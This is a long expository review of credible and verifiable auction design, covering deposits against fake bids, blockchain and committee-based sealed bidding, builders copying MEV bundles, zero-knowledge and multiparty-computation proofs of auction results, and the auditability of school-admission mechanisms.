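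| Bidder's value | Operator's best response | Revenue without a deposit | Revenue with a deposit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | No sale | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 60 | Without a deposit, withhold both fakes; with one, open both | 50 | 0 |
| 60 to 90 | Open 60, withhold 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Above 90 | Open both | 90 | 90 |
| Average | | 32 | 12 |

Without a deposit, the fakes raise her average revenue from 25 to 32. With it, they cut her revenue to 12.

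The simplest way to rule out every such scheme is to set the deposit above the most that anyone could pay. Leaving a fake bid sealed would then cost the operator more than the sale could bring in, so she would open them all. Ferreira and Weinberg show that a much smaller deposit, equal to the optimal reserve price, is enough for a large class of distributions of bidders' values.

Their proof uses the virtual value, which also determines when a fake bid is profitable in an ascending auction. The economist Roger Myerson proved that a strategy-proof auction's average revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when nobody wins. We write r for the reserve, v for a bidder's value, and b for the highest competing bid among the commitments he receives.

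If v is above b, the operator earns the most by opening all the commitments and collecting b. She fixed b without knowing v, so the bidder faces a price that doesn't depend on his own bid, as in any strategy-proof auction. Her average revenue from these cases is therefore the average virtual value of the buyers.

If v is below b, she can sell to this bidder only by withholding at least one bid. He pays at most v and she loses at least r, so she keeps at most v − r. The bidder's virtual value is zero at the reserve. If it rises at least as fast as the value itself, it is at least v − r at v, so she again earns no more than his virtual value.

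An honestly run auction already sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if that value is positive, so the operator can't earn more on average by adding fake bids. Neither this argument nor the size of the deposit depends on the number of bidders.

### When no deposit is large enough

The condition on virtual values limits how common very high values can be. Values spread evenly over a range satisfy it. So do distributions without a maximum, as long as high values become rare at least as quickly as in an exponential distribution. (Economists call this the monotone hazard rate condition.)

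Ferreira and Weinberg also give a distribution of bidder values for which every deposit fails. The lowest value is 1, and the chance that a bidder's value is at least x is 1/x. Any fixed price earns 1 on average. For example, a price of 10 sells one time in ten, and a price of 1,000 sells one time in a thousand. An honest seller facing a single bidder can therefore earn no more than 1 on average.

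Suppose the deposit is 10 and the operator commits to fake bids of 90, 810 and 7,290. If the bidder's value is below 90, the operator opens all three and there is no sale. Otherwise she opens only the fake bids he can beat and withholds the rest. On average she collects 2.78 and loses 0.21 in deposits, for a net gain of 2.57. If the deposit is 1,000 instead, she multiplies her fake bids by 100 and still earns 2.57. Extending the series of fake bids increases her earnings without limit.

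The ladder of fake bids works because each one earns the operator almost as much as it would if it were the only price, and the operator pays penalties so rarely that they hardly matter. No bidder's value is unlimited, so a deposit larger than the highest possible value would in principle stop the operator, but that deposit could be thousands of times the usual price.

Some distributions fall between these extremes, with a virtual value that rises steadily but more slowly than the value. For example, the chance of exceeding x might be 1/x², so that one bidder in 100 has a value above 10. With a single real bidder, a deposit that is a fixed multiple of the reserve is enough to deter the operator from inventing bids. With several real bidders, Ferreira and Weinberg's auction leaves the operator a small gain that no deposit removes entirely.

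### Taking the operator out of the middle

That remaining gain comes from the operator's control of the messages. Suppose two bidders, A and B, have values drawn from the 1/x² distribution, and the deposit is 10. The operator collects both commitments, forwards them, and asks A to open his before she has finished the first round with B. A reveals a bid of 50. She then sends B another commitment, for a bid of 60, supposedly from a third bidder.

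If B bid less than 50, she opens everything and A wins at the honest price. If B bid more than 60, he pays 60 instead of 50. If he bid between 50 and 60, she withholds the fake bid and loses 10. When B has outbid A, there is a 69 per cent chance that he bid more than 60, so she gains 3.9 on average. A never hears of the third bidder, and B can't tell that A opened early.

With an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the optimal reserve is also 10 and the same trick fails. When B outbids A, he does so by more than 10 only 37 per cent of the time, however high A's bid is, and the operator loses 2.6 on average.

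*Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* proposes removing this opportunity by having bidders post their commitments and openings where everyone can see them at once, for example on a blockchain or other public ledger. The operator can still add fake bids and refuse to open them, but she can no longer show different commitments to different bidders or add a commitment after the first opening. This makes the auction fully credible for the intermediate distributions too.

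The proofs show that the deposits in the table are sufficient, assuming ten bidders where the number of bidders matters. Smaller deposits may be enough for the third row.

| How common very high values are | Deposit with private messages | Deposit with public broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible above a known maximum | Just over the maximum | Just over the maximum |
| At least as rare as in an exponential distribution | The optimal reserve | The optimal reserve |
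| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x² | None removes the gain; 160,000 times the reserve limits it to about 1 per cent | 80 times the reserve |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x | None | None |

Even 80 times the reserve is a large deposit. In that example the reserve is 1 and an honest auction with ten bidders sells for about 2.8 on average, so each bidder would have to lock up almost 30 times the expected price. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* names large collateral as its main limitation. The seller also has to know which row applies, and she will usually have only a handful of past sales as evidence about the highest values.

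### More rounds or more items

A seller who is willing to use more rounds doesn't need to know how common high values are. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, 2022) combines commitments with an ascending price. The commitments keep the auction credible even though a bidder who has dropped out may get a second chance to win. The design works for every distribution of values, and the average number of rounds stays constant, but the worst case has no fixed limit, which would be awkward for a sale with a hard deadline.

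*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) extends both designs to sales with several winners. The extension requires the rule about who can win together to be a matroid, which means it meets two conditions. If a group of bidders can all win, so can any part of it. And if one permitted group is larger than another, the smaller group can add some bidder from the larger one who isn't already in it and still be permitted.

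Selling five identical prints meets both conditions, because any group of up to five bidders can win. A sale of licences with a separate limit for each region also meets them. A sale of two vases does not meet both if one bidder wants the pair and two others want one vase each. The two single-vase bidders can win together, but neither can win alongside the bidder who wants the pair.

The operator has more ways to cheat when she sells several items. She can announce six prints when she has only five, as long as one of her fake bidders wins the sixth. If the rules treat some kinds of bidder differently, she can also choose which kind each fake bidder is. Ganesh and Zhang prove that deposits large enough for one item are also enough for several when all messages are public. If messages are private, selling several items requires larger deposits.

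They also prove that the two-round auction isn't credible in general for rules that aren't matroids, or for thin-tailed distributions if the deposit is below the reserve. One of Ferreira and Weinberg's examples shows why the deposit can't be smaller than the reserve. A single bidder's value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the honest price is 1. The operator commits to a fake bid of 2. If the bidder's value is 2, she opens the fake bid and collects 2. If his value is 1, she withholds the fake bid and collects 1 minus the deposit. With a deposit of 1, she averages 1, the same as she would by being honest. With a deposit of 0.5, she would average 1.25.

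### Who writes the ledger?

A public ledger transfers control of the messages from the operator to someone else. Ethereum, a large blockchain, adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. For each block, a single participant, called the proposer, decides which transactions to include, and the proposer may also want to win the auction.

*Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest proposer can leave out every rival bid until the deadline and win with an offer close to zero. The auction program on the ledger can't prevent this, because it processes only the bids that reach it. Sealing the bids hides the amounts, but a proposer who sees that nobody else has bid knows he can offer very little. Where prices move quickly, even the time of a sealed bid gives some indication of its amount.

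Deposits create a further risk. A proposer can make an honest rival look like a defaulter by letting the rival's commitment through but blocking its opening. Under the rules of the Deferred Revelation Auction, the rival's deposit would then go to the winner, who might be the proposer.

Alpos and colleagues propose a protocol that relies on two committees. A bidder first makes one deposit, which covers any number of auctions. For each auction, he sends a sealed bid to a committee of timestampers and proves in zero knowledge that he has a valid deposit, without revealing who he is. Each timestamper signs the sealed bid with the current time, and the protocol uses the median as the bid's time. As long as most of the committee is honest, dishonest members can't make a late bid look early. If a bidder asks for timestamps on two different bids in the same auction, the committee can prove it and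 he forfeits his deposit.

After the deadline, the bidder sends his actual bid and the signed times to a second committee. Each member lists the highest valid bid they have received, and the network rejects any block that leaves out the highest bid on the lists, so only one member of this committee needs to be honest. Only the winning bid goes on the ledger, so the losers don't pay a transaction fee.

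The calculations are fast. On a laptop, the proof that a bidder has a deposit took 47 milliseconds with 256 registered bidders and 159 milliseconds with more than four billion. A second proof, which ties the bid to a particular auction, took 13 milliseconds. Checking either proof took about one millisecond. Most of the delay comes from the network. Honest bidders must send their bids early to allow for slow messages and differences between clocks, and dishonest bidders can use those clock differences to bid slightly after the deadline.

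Alpos and colleagues say that none of the six earlier designs they compare with their own fully hides bids while also counting every timely bid and sparing losing bidders the fees. But their design depends on an anonymous messaging system with a guaranteed delivery time, and they acknowledge that no existing system combines strong anonymity, speed and such a guarantee. They also say that if most of the timestampers colluded, the worst outcome would be that some bids received no valid timestamp. This seems too optimistic, because a dishonest majority would control the median timestamp and could also backdate a bid written after its author had seen the others.

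The protocol doesn't stop a seller from registering fake bidders and submitting their bids on time. It only makes withholding those bids costly, and the paper leaves open how large the penalty should be. Ferreira and Weinberg's results suggest that, for a single auction with thin-tailed values, it should be at least the optimal reserve price.

### When the bid itself is worth copying

Some bids on Ethereum contain a trading idea as well as a number, unlike a bid for a painting, which is only a number and is useless to a rival who learns it after the deadline. Traders called searchers look for trades whose profit depends on the order of transactions, such as buying a token on one exchange and immediately selling it for more on another. A searcher sends the required transactions as a bundle to a builder, a firm that assembles blocks, and adds a tip as a bid for a place in the block. The builder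 is supposed to run a sealed first-price auction among the searchers.

Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, study a builder who copies the winning bundle instead. Suppose a bundle would earn 100 and the searcher has offered a tip of 60. The builder puts its own version of the trade in the block and keeps the profit. The searcher's transactions then fail, and under the usual terms he pays nothing. The builder hasn't invented a bid or misstated a price, so a format that is credible in Akbarpour and Li's sense doesn't help.

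The searcher can protect himself by bidding more. If the builder could capture only 74 of the 100 by copying, a tip of 74 makes copying pointless and leaves the searcher 26. A tip of 60 would leave him 40, but only if the builder is honest, so the higher tip is better for him once the chance of being copied exceeds 35 per cent. In the model, searchers with the most valuable opportunities pay the higher tip, and the rest risk being copied.

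Adadurov and colleagues apply the model to 2.2 million bundles from September 2024 to August 2025. These earned $168.5 million, of which $101.3 million went to builders as tips. The table shows how much more, in millions of dollars, the builders could have gained by copying.

| Type of trade | Tips paid | Estimated extra gain from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich (trading just before and after someone else's order) | 57.8 | 7.3 |
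| Arbitrage between exchanges | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Backrun (trading just after someone else's order) | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| Liquidation of under-secured loans | 7.0 | 12.4 |

The total is $49.4 million, almost half the tips. Sandwiches are easy to copy, but searchers compete so hard for them that they already pass on nearly all the profit. Liquidations are rare, with only 4,759 in the data, and the estimated gain from copying one averages about $2,600.

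These figures estimate what builders could gain by copying trades, but the study doesn't measure how often they copy. The estimates also depend on how much of each trade's profit a builder could capture, which Adadurov and colleagues infer from tips on the most valuable bundles. They assume that searchers paid these tips for protection against copying, though strong competition could produce the same tips. The arbitrage figures fit the model poorly. The model implies that searchers with the most valuable trades should pay about 74 per cent of the profit in tips, yet tips came to only 35 per cent of all arbitrage profits. A few very large trades account for much of the estimated gain, and searchers seem to have paid relatively small tips on them.

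Adadurov and colleagues recommend limiting what the builder can see when it picks the winner, making copying harder, or making copying visible and punishable. A commitment could hide the bundle until the builder has picked a winner. But someone has to read the bundle before the network can run it, so the rules must also stop the builder from replacing the bundle once it is revealed.

### Deposits, delays and lost connections

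The deposits are meant to deter the operator, but honest bidders have to pay them too. If bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each bidder must lock up 50 until the auction ends. Someone who can afford the painting but not the extra 50 may have to stay away.

Alpos and colleagues' deposit is larger because it covers many auctions. A user can obtain timestamps in up to 3n − 1 auctions before the system excludes him for not opening his bids, where n is the number of auctions that can run at the same time. The deposit must cover the penalty for all of them. If ten auctions can run at once and the penalty is 50 for each withheld bid, the deposit is 1,450.

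The second round also takes time, which matters in online advertising, the setting Ferreira and Weinberg had in mind. Two quick rounds of private messages might be possible before a page loads, but a ledger that adds a block every 12 seconds is far too slow. Advertising exchanges would therefore need either thin-tailed values or a faster way to broadcast bids. Other protocols use encryption that anyone can break after a fixed time, so nobody can keep a bid sealed forever, but the wait lengthens the auction.

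The Deferred Revelation Auction treats a bidder who loses his connection between the two rounds like a cheat. The bidder who offered 70 for the painting would forfeit 50 to the winner, even though he was going to lose anyway. Alpos and colleagues are more lenient, letting a user who missed several auctions recover his deposit by revealing the bids he made and proving that he made none in the others.

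Bidders who stay online give up some privacy. When the bidder who offered 70 opens his commitment, he gets his deposit back, but every other bidder learns what he was willing to pay. The protocol therefore does not address bidders' reluctance to reveal their values, which Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn described.

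## Can an operator prove the result without revealing the losing bids?

In the Deferred Revelation Auction, bidders check the price by reading everyone else's bids. Cryptographers have also designed auctions in which bidders can check the winner and the price while most bids stay hidden. With each design, bidders still have to trust a second company, a chip maker or the operator herself.

### Why bidders want secrecy

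Revealing a bid can weaken a company in later negotiations, as Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn noted, and can also show rivals how good the company's technology is. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2026) adds an example where the operator also wanted less information. A spectrum auction in New Zealand revealed that a winner would have paid far more than it did, and the public blamed the government.

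Hiding the bids from other bidders doesn't stop the operator from using them. *Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design*, by Naor, Pinkas and Sumner, describes a bidder who offers $1,000 in an honest second-price auction and pays $600. The next day, the operator auctions another unit of the same product with a reserve of $999, without having broken the rules of either auction.

The result always reveals some information. In a second-price auction, the winner can usually infer the second-highest bid from the price. With bids of 100, 70 and 40 for the painting, the operator can't hide the 70 from the winner, but she could in principle hide the 100 and the 40 from everyone except the bidders who made them.

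### Proving that the price is right

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The operator first has to say exactly what she is proving. Suppose each bidder has committed to a bid, and she announces that bidder w wins at price p. Writing b for the committed bids, she has to prove that:

- p = b_s for some bidder s other than w
- b_w ≥ p
- b_j ≤ p for every bidder j other than w

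The first line stops the auctioneer from charging 99 for the painting, because nobody committed to a bid of 99. The other two mean that the winner's bid was the highest and that the auctioneer hasn't skipped a losing bid above the price. The seller can set a reserve by committing to a bid as well. If that bid is the highest, the painting stays unsold.

*Practical Secrecy-Preserving, Verifiably Correct and Trustworthy Auctions* (Parkes, Rabin and colleagues, 2006) describes an auction that uses such a proof. Each bidder encrypts his bid with the operator's public key but at first sends her only a fingerprint of the encrypted bid, so she has nothing to decrypt. She gives him a signed receipt. At the deadline she posts all the fingerprints on a public bulletin board, and anyone who holds a receipt but can't find his fingerprint can appeal. The bidders then release the encrypted bids, which everyone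 can check against the fingerprints. The operator decrypts them privately, works out the result and posts the proof.

The encryption scheme, invented by Pascal Paillier, allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. Anyone can combine an encryption of 40 with an encryption of 30 to get an encryption of 70, without learning any of the three numbers. Subtraction works too, so if two of the posted bids are encryptions of 70 and 40, every bidder can compute an encryption of their difference. The operator then only has to show that the hidden difference isn't negative.

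Proving that the difference isn't negative is awkward because the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so −30 looks like an enormous positive number. The operator therefore proves that the difference is small. She posts a "test set" containing encryptions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^33, mixed in random order with an equal number of encrypted zeros. For a difference of 30, she picks the encryptions of 2, 4, 8 and 16, plus enough zeros to make 34 numbers in all. Anyone can add up her selection in encrypted form, and she shows that the total matches the difference. No selection from a valid test set adds up to an enormous number, so the difference can't be negative. Nobody else learns that the difference is 30, because only she can tell which numbers she picked.

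The operator could still cheat by using an invalid test set. To prevent this, she posts 40 test sets for each claim. All the bidders contribute to a random string that selects 20 of the sets. She opens those for inspection and repeats the proof with each of the other 20. A false claim passes only if exactly 20 sets are invalid and none of them is selected for inspection. The probability of that is less than 8 in a trillion.

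An auction with k bidders needs k proofs that the bids are in the permitted range and k − 1 comparisons, for a total of five claims in the painting auction. The operator also gives the winner the random number used to encrypt the second-highest bid, so that he can encrypt 70 with it and check that the result matches the posted one.

The proof reveals whose bid set the price, because everyone can see which encrypted bid the operator compares with all the others. She can reveal the amount only to the winner, and a bidder who wants to stay anonymous can bid through a proxy.

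On an ordinary PC in 2006, a proof for 100 bidders took about two hours to prepare and less than half an hour to check. For 10,000 bidders, preparation would have taken 8.7 days on one machine, though several machines can share the work. (The millisecond proofs in Alpos and colleagues' ledger protocol establish much less, such as that a bidder has paid a deposit.)

In this design, the operator sees every bid once the auction has closed. Parkes and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a system that one company could run and that businesses could understand. They relied on contracts and the operator's reputation to prevent later leaks. The proof would not have helped the bidder who faced a reserve of $999 the next day. The design also lets a bidder prove to a cartel what he bid, which makes it easier for the cartel to enforce an agreement to bid low.

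### Proving something about hidden rules

A seller may also want to keep the auction's rules secret. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) applies the same kind of proof to those rules. The seller commits to the rules without showing them to anyone, then proves that they have some property bidders care about, for example that bidding one's true value is best. After the bidding, she proves that the result follows from the rules she committed to.

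This could help the house seller who doesn't want to reveal the lowest price she would accept. She could fix a reserve before hearing any bids, and buyers could verify that it was fixed without learning what it was, though they couldn't judge whether it was reasonable. One of the paper's applications is bargaining with offers that are hidden but binding.

### Dividing the operator's work

Multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from secret inputs that none of them sees in full. Naor and colleagues proposed a version for auctions in 1999, in which the operator never learns the losing bids. It adds a second company, the auction issuer, which might be a bank that provides this service to many small auction sites. The issuer writes a scrambled program that the operator runs.

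The program is a circuit of simple logical steps, called gates, that act on zeros and ones. For every wire in the circuit, the issuer picks two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate comes with a small table of locked entries. The two keys that arrive at a gate unlock exactly one entry, which contains the key for the next wire. The operator works through the circuit without knowing whether any key stands for 0 or 1. At the end, a table signed by the issuer translates the last few keys into the winner's name and the price.

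The operator also has to get the right starting keys without learning the bids, which she does through a procedure called oblivious transfer. For each binary digit of his bid, the bidder determines which of the issuer's two keys reaches the operator. The issuer doesn't find out which key she received, and she doesn't find out whether it stands for 0 or 1. In the painting auction, she would learn that the first bidder won and owes 70, but not that he bid 100 or which of the others bid 70.

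Bidders can check the operator's work, since she can get the final keys only by running the program. The issuer also signs a list of fingerprints of the messages it received, so each bidder can confirm that his bid was included. A dishonest issuer might write a program that always picks a friend as the winner. To guard against this, the operator can ask for several scrambled copies of the program, have the issuer unscramble half of them for inspection, and run the rest. Naor and colleagues thought two copies might be enough, because an issuer caught cheating once would lose its credibility.

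With 1,000 bidders and a million possible prices, the tables take up about 6 megabytes, which was manageable even in 1999. Bidders worry most that the operator and the issuer might collude, because together they could read every bid. A company that runs both servers therefore protects its customers only against outside hackers.

Parkes and colleagues argued that a single operator is more realistic commercially. They also warned that when a protocol requires bidders to take part in the computation, those who realise they have lost may refuse to finish. The first objection applies to Naor, Pinkas and Sumner's design, but the second hardly does, since each bidder sends only one message.

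In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers used multiparty computation to trade contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the crop. Danisco would have learned how profitable their farms were if it had seen their bids. According to *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009), by Bogetoft and colleagues, the farmers' software split each bid into three shares. One went to Danisco, one to the growers' association and one to the research project that had built the system. A single share reveals nothing about a bid. The three parties took about half an hour to jointly compute the price at which supply met demand. The farmers had to trust that no two parties would pool their shares, which would have let them read the bids, and that all three would run the agreed program. These assumptions were reasonable because the growers' association had little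 reason to help Danisco spy on its members.

The method also works without prices. Naor and colleagues suggested using it to match doctors with hospitals, so that doctors could rank hospitals without showing their rankings to the office that runs the match, but noted that the standard matching algorithm is cumbersome to express as a circuit.

### Running the auction on trusted hardware

An operator can instead run the auction on a processor that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement that a program with a certain fingerprint ran on a genuine chip. If the operator has published her code, bidders can compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the one in the attestation. Bidders encrypt their bids so that only the program can read them, and the program releases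 only the winner and the price.

An attestation identifies the code, but someone still has to read the code to check that it applies the second-price rule. Bidders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Physical attacks published in 2025 weakened the protection against people with that access, which an auction operator usually has.

Parkes and colleagues recommended proofs even for auctions run on trusted hardware, because bidders can't see what a sealed machine is doing. If proofs are required, an attacker who breaks into the chip may be able to read the bids but can't prove a false price. *Highly Efficient Secrecy-Preserving Proofs of Correctness of Computations and Applications*, by Rabin, Servedio and Thorpe, presents a faster kind of proof for auctions and other computations, in a model that a secure processor can also implement.

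### Platforms that cheat the seller

The tools described so far protect bidders from an operator who favours the seller. A platform can also cheat the seller by quoting the buyer a higher price and keeping the difference. Chung, Wu and Shi, in *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, treat the platform and the seller as separate parties. In their model, either may cheat alone, the platform may collude with the seller or with buyers, and anyone can register under false names. They find limits that remain even if multiparty computation carries out the rules perfectly.

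If an auction gives buyers no reason to lie and the platform no reason to collude with a single buyer, the platform's fee can't depend on the auction's revenue. Suppose there are two bidders, and the platform takes 10 per cent of the price and colludes with the one who values the painting at 70. He bids 71 instead. Out of 30 auctions in which the other bidder's value is between 70 and 100, the false bid raises the commission by 0.1 in about 29. In the remaining one, the colluding bidder wins and overpays by about 0.5. In total, the pair gains about 2.9 and loses about 0.5. They don't need to learn the other bid to do this, so encrypting the bids doesn't remove the incentive to collude.

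Chung and colleagues also prove that no auction can both give buyers a reason to be honest and remove every gain from collusion between the platform and two buyers. Ruling out collusion with even one buyer requires the platform to post some information publicly, unless the seller is online during the auction and the participants have certified cryptographic keys.

Within these limits, they design a second-price auction with a reserve and a fixed platform fee. A single untrusted platform can run it in a small number of rounds that doesn't grow with the number of bidders. Honesty is the best strategy for each buyer, for the platform, and for the platform acting with one buyer, assuming none of them can break the encryption. For the seller, alone or acting with the platform, honesty is best only on average, and only if buyers' values follow a suitable distribution.

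### Privacy from the seller can make cheating easier

Without cryptography, hiding bids from the seller can give her a way to cheat. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) studies sellers who run a second-price auction by asking bidders questions in private. Its privacy condition requires only that the seller learn nothing that distinguishes between two losing values below the price.

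Suppose three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1, all values are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the first bidder wins ties. The seller could start at 100 and work down, asking each bidder whether his value is at least the current number. The first bidder says yes at 100. The seller continues with the other two until the second bidder says yes at 10, which sets the price. She never finds out whether the third bidder's value is 1 or 2. But she learns the winner's value before she learns the price, so she can charge him 100 and let him believe that a rival also had a value of 100.

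If the operator raises the price step by step instead, the third bidder says yes at 1 and no at 2, so she learns his exact value, but she never learns how high the winner would have gone. Nakamura and Okamoto show that if she has to sell the item, an ascending auction of this kind can leave her no safe deviation that sometimes raises revenue and never lowers it.

They prove that the conflict is unavoidable with at least three bidders and three possible values, whatever questions the seller asks. Suppose the seller asks one bidder the first question that gives her any information. The other two might both have values of 100, in which case the price is 100 and he loses with any lower value. The privacy condition therefore requires him to give the same answer for every value below 100, so the question can only reveal whether his value is exactly 100. If it is, the seller can work out all his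 later answers. She can therefore question the others first and, if he wins, send him the messages and price he would have received against the strongest rivals he could beat.

A value of exactly 100 may be rare, but the possible gain in the descending version is large. With three bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the seller can overcharge by about 25 on average, the whole gap between the two highest values. Any version with whole-number values that prevents this kind of cheating can guarantee the promised privacy to at most two bidders.

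The theorem assumes that the seller follows a fixed plan without randomising, talks to each bidder privately, and shares no common record with them. Cryptography changes the last two. Parkes and colleagues' bulletin board shows all bidders the same set of sealed bids, so the operator can't justify a price of 100 with a bid that isn't on the board, but she still reads the losing bids afterwards. The design with an auction issuer hides the losing bids from her too, as long as she and the issuer don't collude. It also uses random keys, which the theorem's first assumption rules out.

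Nakamura and Okamoto show that an auction can be both credible and private in their sense, even without encryption, if every bidder receives the same announcement of the price and the name of the bidder who set it. But all the bidders then learn what that losing bidder was willing to pay. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm the price without revealing it to the other losers.

### Private from the operator or from other bidders

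Gao and Tang find a more general trade-off when the operator talks to bidders one at a time and nobody uses cryptography. Beyond a certain point, the operator can learn less only if the bidders learn more. The table shows what each side learns in the standard formats.

| Format | What the operator learns | What a losing bidder learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Every bid | Someone bid more |
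| Dutch (descending) | The winning bid | The exact winning bid |
| Sealed second-price | Every bid | Someone bid more |
| Ascending | Every value except the winner's | Someone was willing to pay more |

The Dutch auction hides losing bids from the operator, but when it ends, the losers learn the price at which the item sold. Neither it nor the sealed first-price auction is more private than the other in every respect. The sealed second-price auction has no privacy advantage over the ascending auction, because the operator learns more from it and the bidders learn the same from both.

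Whether it matters more to hide bids from competitors or from the operator depends on the sale. In a one-off auction for a construction contract, a company may mostly want to hide its costs from competitors. In repeated auctions of ad space, the operator is the bigger concern because she can use earlier bids to set reserve prices in later auctions.

Gao and Tang leave cryptography out partly because participants have to understand it or trust it, and because quantum computers may eventually break some schemes. Even without quantum computers, encrypted bids can lose their secrecy, because anyone who copied them from the bulletin board can wait until breaking the encryption becomes practical. Parkes and colleagues reported that experts expected the shorter of their two key lengths to be safe until 2010 and the longer until 2030.

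### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof covers only the bids that the operator admitted. In Parkes and colleagues' auction, a bidder can send a fingerprint of his bid to both the operator and notaries, such as law firms. If the operator ignores him, the notaries can testify that he submitted a bid on time, provided that most of them are honest. Notaries can't help someone whom the operator refused to register, or an advertiser whose buying tool withheld his bid, as Google's allegedly did under Bernanke. In both cases, the proof would still correctly show that the price followed from the remaining bids.

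A proof also cannot show whether a bidder is real or an accomplice of the seller. Parkes and colleagues write that their design removes the danger of shill bidding because the seller has to commit to her reserve price like any other bidder. This seems too strong, since she can still have an accomplice bid before the deadline.

The design does prevent the accomplice from waiting to see the other bids before deciding whether to open his own. In the version that Parkes and colleagues prefer, bidders add a second layer of encryption, and an independent service publishes the key to it after the deadline. The operator can then open every bid, so the ladder of fake bids fails even without deposits. The service has to be trustworthy, because an operator who got the key early could read the bids before the deadline. As in the Deferred Revelation Auction, a fake bid that the accomplice can't withdraw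 can be profitable only if the seller's published reserve was lower than the best reserve.

The seller may also have chosen her reserve with inside knowledge. If she sets it at $999 because she saw yesterday's bid of $1,000, the proof will still confirm that $999 is the right price. Hiding yesterday's bids from her would have prevented this, but she would still know that yesterday's winner was willing to pay at least $600. If the auction's rules allow it, Naor, Pinkas and Sumner's system can also give the operator statistics such as the average bid, which she can use to set the next reserve.

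## What can an audit detect, and how many participants must compare notes?

The inspector general of Chicago's school board audited more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions from the 2016–17 admission year, and nearly 6,900 failed. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, quote the inspector general's account of the causes. Some principals knew the rules and broke them. Several screened out applicants for reasons such as attendance, and one improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. But many principals didn't know all the rules, which were scattered across several places, and some admissions may have failed only because of paperwork mistakes.

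The 38 per cent failure rate is therefore not a rate of cheating. The inspector general learned about the causes by interviewing the principals of 30 schools, which had more than 500 failures between them. A rejected family can't do that, so it knows only that another child has the place, not whether the reason was a favour or a clerical error.

In 2020, Boston's school district wrongly turned dozens of students away from its most prestigious schools because of an internal miscommunication. A tutor discovered the mistake, which the district's own audit had missed, after noticing that a student's grades didn't match the official admission score. Möller (2026) also reports in *Transparent matching mechanisms* that a similar error occurred in 2023 despite an external audit. The tutor needed only one student's records, but other breaches can be detected only if several participants combine what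 they know.

### Counting the participants

Grigoryan and Möller measure how many. In their model, each participant knows his own report and his own result. A group detects a breach if its members' results could not have occurred under the rules, whatever everyone else reported. The auditability index is the number of participants who must pool what they know to be sure of detecting any departure from the rules:

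index = the maximum, over all wrong results, of the size of the smallest group that detects the result.

The index used here also takes the worst case over everything participants might have reported. It does not distinguish mistakes from fraud or assume anything about what the operator wants, whereas Akbarpour and Li assume the operator wants revenue. Grigoryan and Möller show that only very restrictive allocation rules, which violate basic notions of efficiency, have an index of one, so in practice the index ranges from two to the total number of participants.

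The first-price auction has an index of two. If the bids for the painting are 100, 70 and 40 and the operator gives it to the friend who bid 70, the highest bidder and the friend can detect the cheating by comparing bids. In a second-price auction, detecting an overcharge can require every bidder. If the operator charges the winner 99, the winner and the bidder who offered 70 can't prove that the price is wrong, because the third bidder might have offered 99. With 1,000 bidders, 999 could compare bids and still not know whether the last one had offered 99.

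The figure of two for the first-price auction holds only if one of the bidders gets the painting. If the operator secretly keeps it, all three bidders have to compare notes to find out.

### Two ways to assign school places

School authorities commonly use one of two procedures. Both start with families' ranked lists of schools and each school's priority scores for the applicants.

Under Immediate Acceptance, the authority first considers each student at the school she ranked first. Each school takes the applicants with the highest scores until it is full, and these places are final. The authority then considers the remaining students at their second choices, but only where places are left, and so on down the lists.

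Deferred Acceptance also starts with first choices, but the places are provisional. A rejected student applies to the next school on her list, which compares her with the students it has accepted so far and may drop one of them to make room. The dropped student then applies to her next choice. Places become final only when there are no more rejections.

The following example adapts a proof by Grigoryan and Möller in *Auditability in School Choice*. Three schools have one place each.

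| Student | First choice | Second choice | Score at North | Score at South | Score at West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Ben | South | North | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Cara | West | North | 80 | 80 | 90 |

The three students have different first choices, so both procedures should give each student that choice. Suppose the authority instead sends Ana to South and Ben to North.

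If the authority had promised Immediate Acceptance, Ana and Ben could expose the swap by comparing lists. Ana ranked North first and Ben ranked it second. Under that rule, North's only place had to go to someone who ranked it first, so the authority broke its promise by giving it to Ben. Grigoryan and Möller prove that such a pair always exists. A wronged student and the student who holds her place will find that he ranked the school lower than she did, or ranked it equally high but has a lower score.

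If the authority had promised Deferred Acceptance, Ana and Ben would find the result odd, since they would both gain by trading places. But it could have come about honestly if Cara had ranked North first:

1. Ana and Cara apply to North, which keeps Cara (80) and rejects Ana (70).
2. Ana applies to South, which keeps her (90) and drops Ben (70).
3. Ben applies to North, which keeps him (90) and drops Cara (80).
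4. Cara ends up at West.

Ana and Ben can rule this out only by asking Cara what she ranked first. Likewise, Ana and Cara cannot rule out that Ben preferred North, and Ben and Cara cannot rule out that Ana preferred South. Grigoryan and Möller's proof extends this to any number of students, because a single student left out of the comparison could always have set off a similar chain of rejections.

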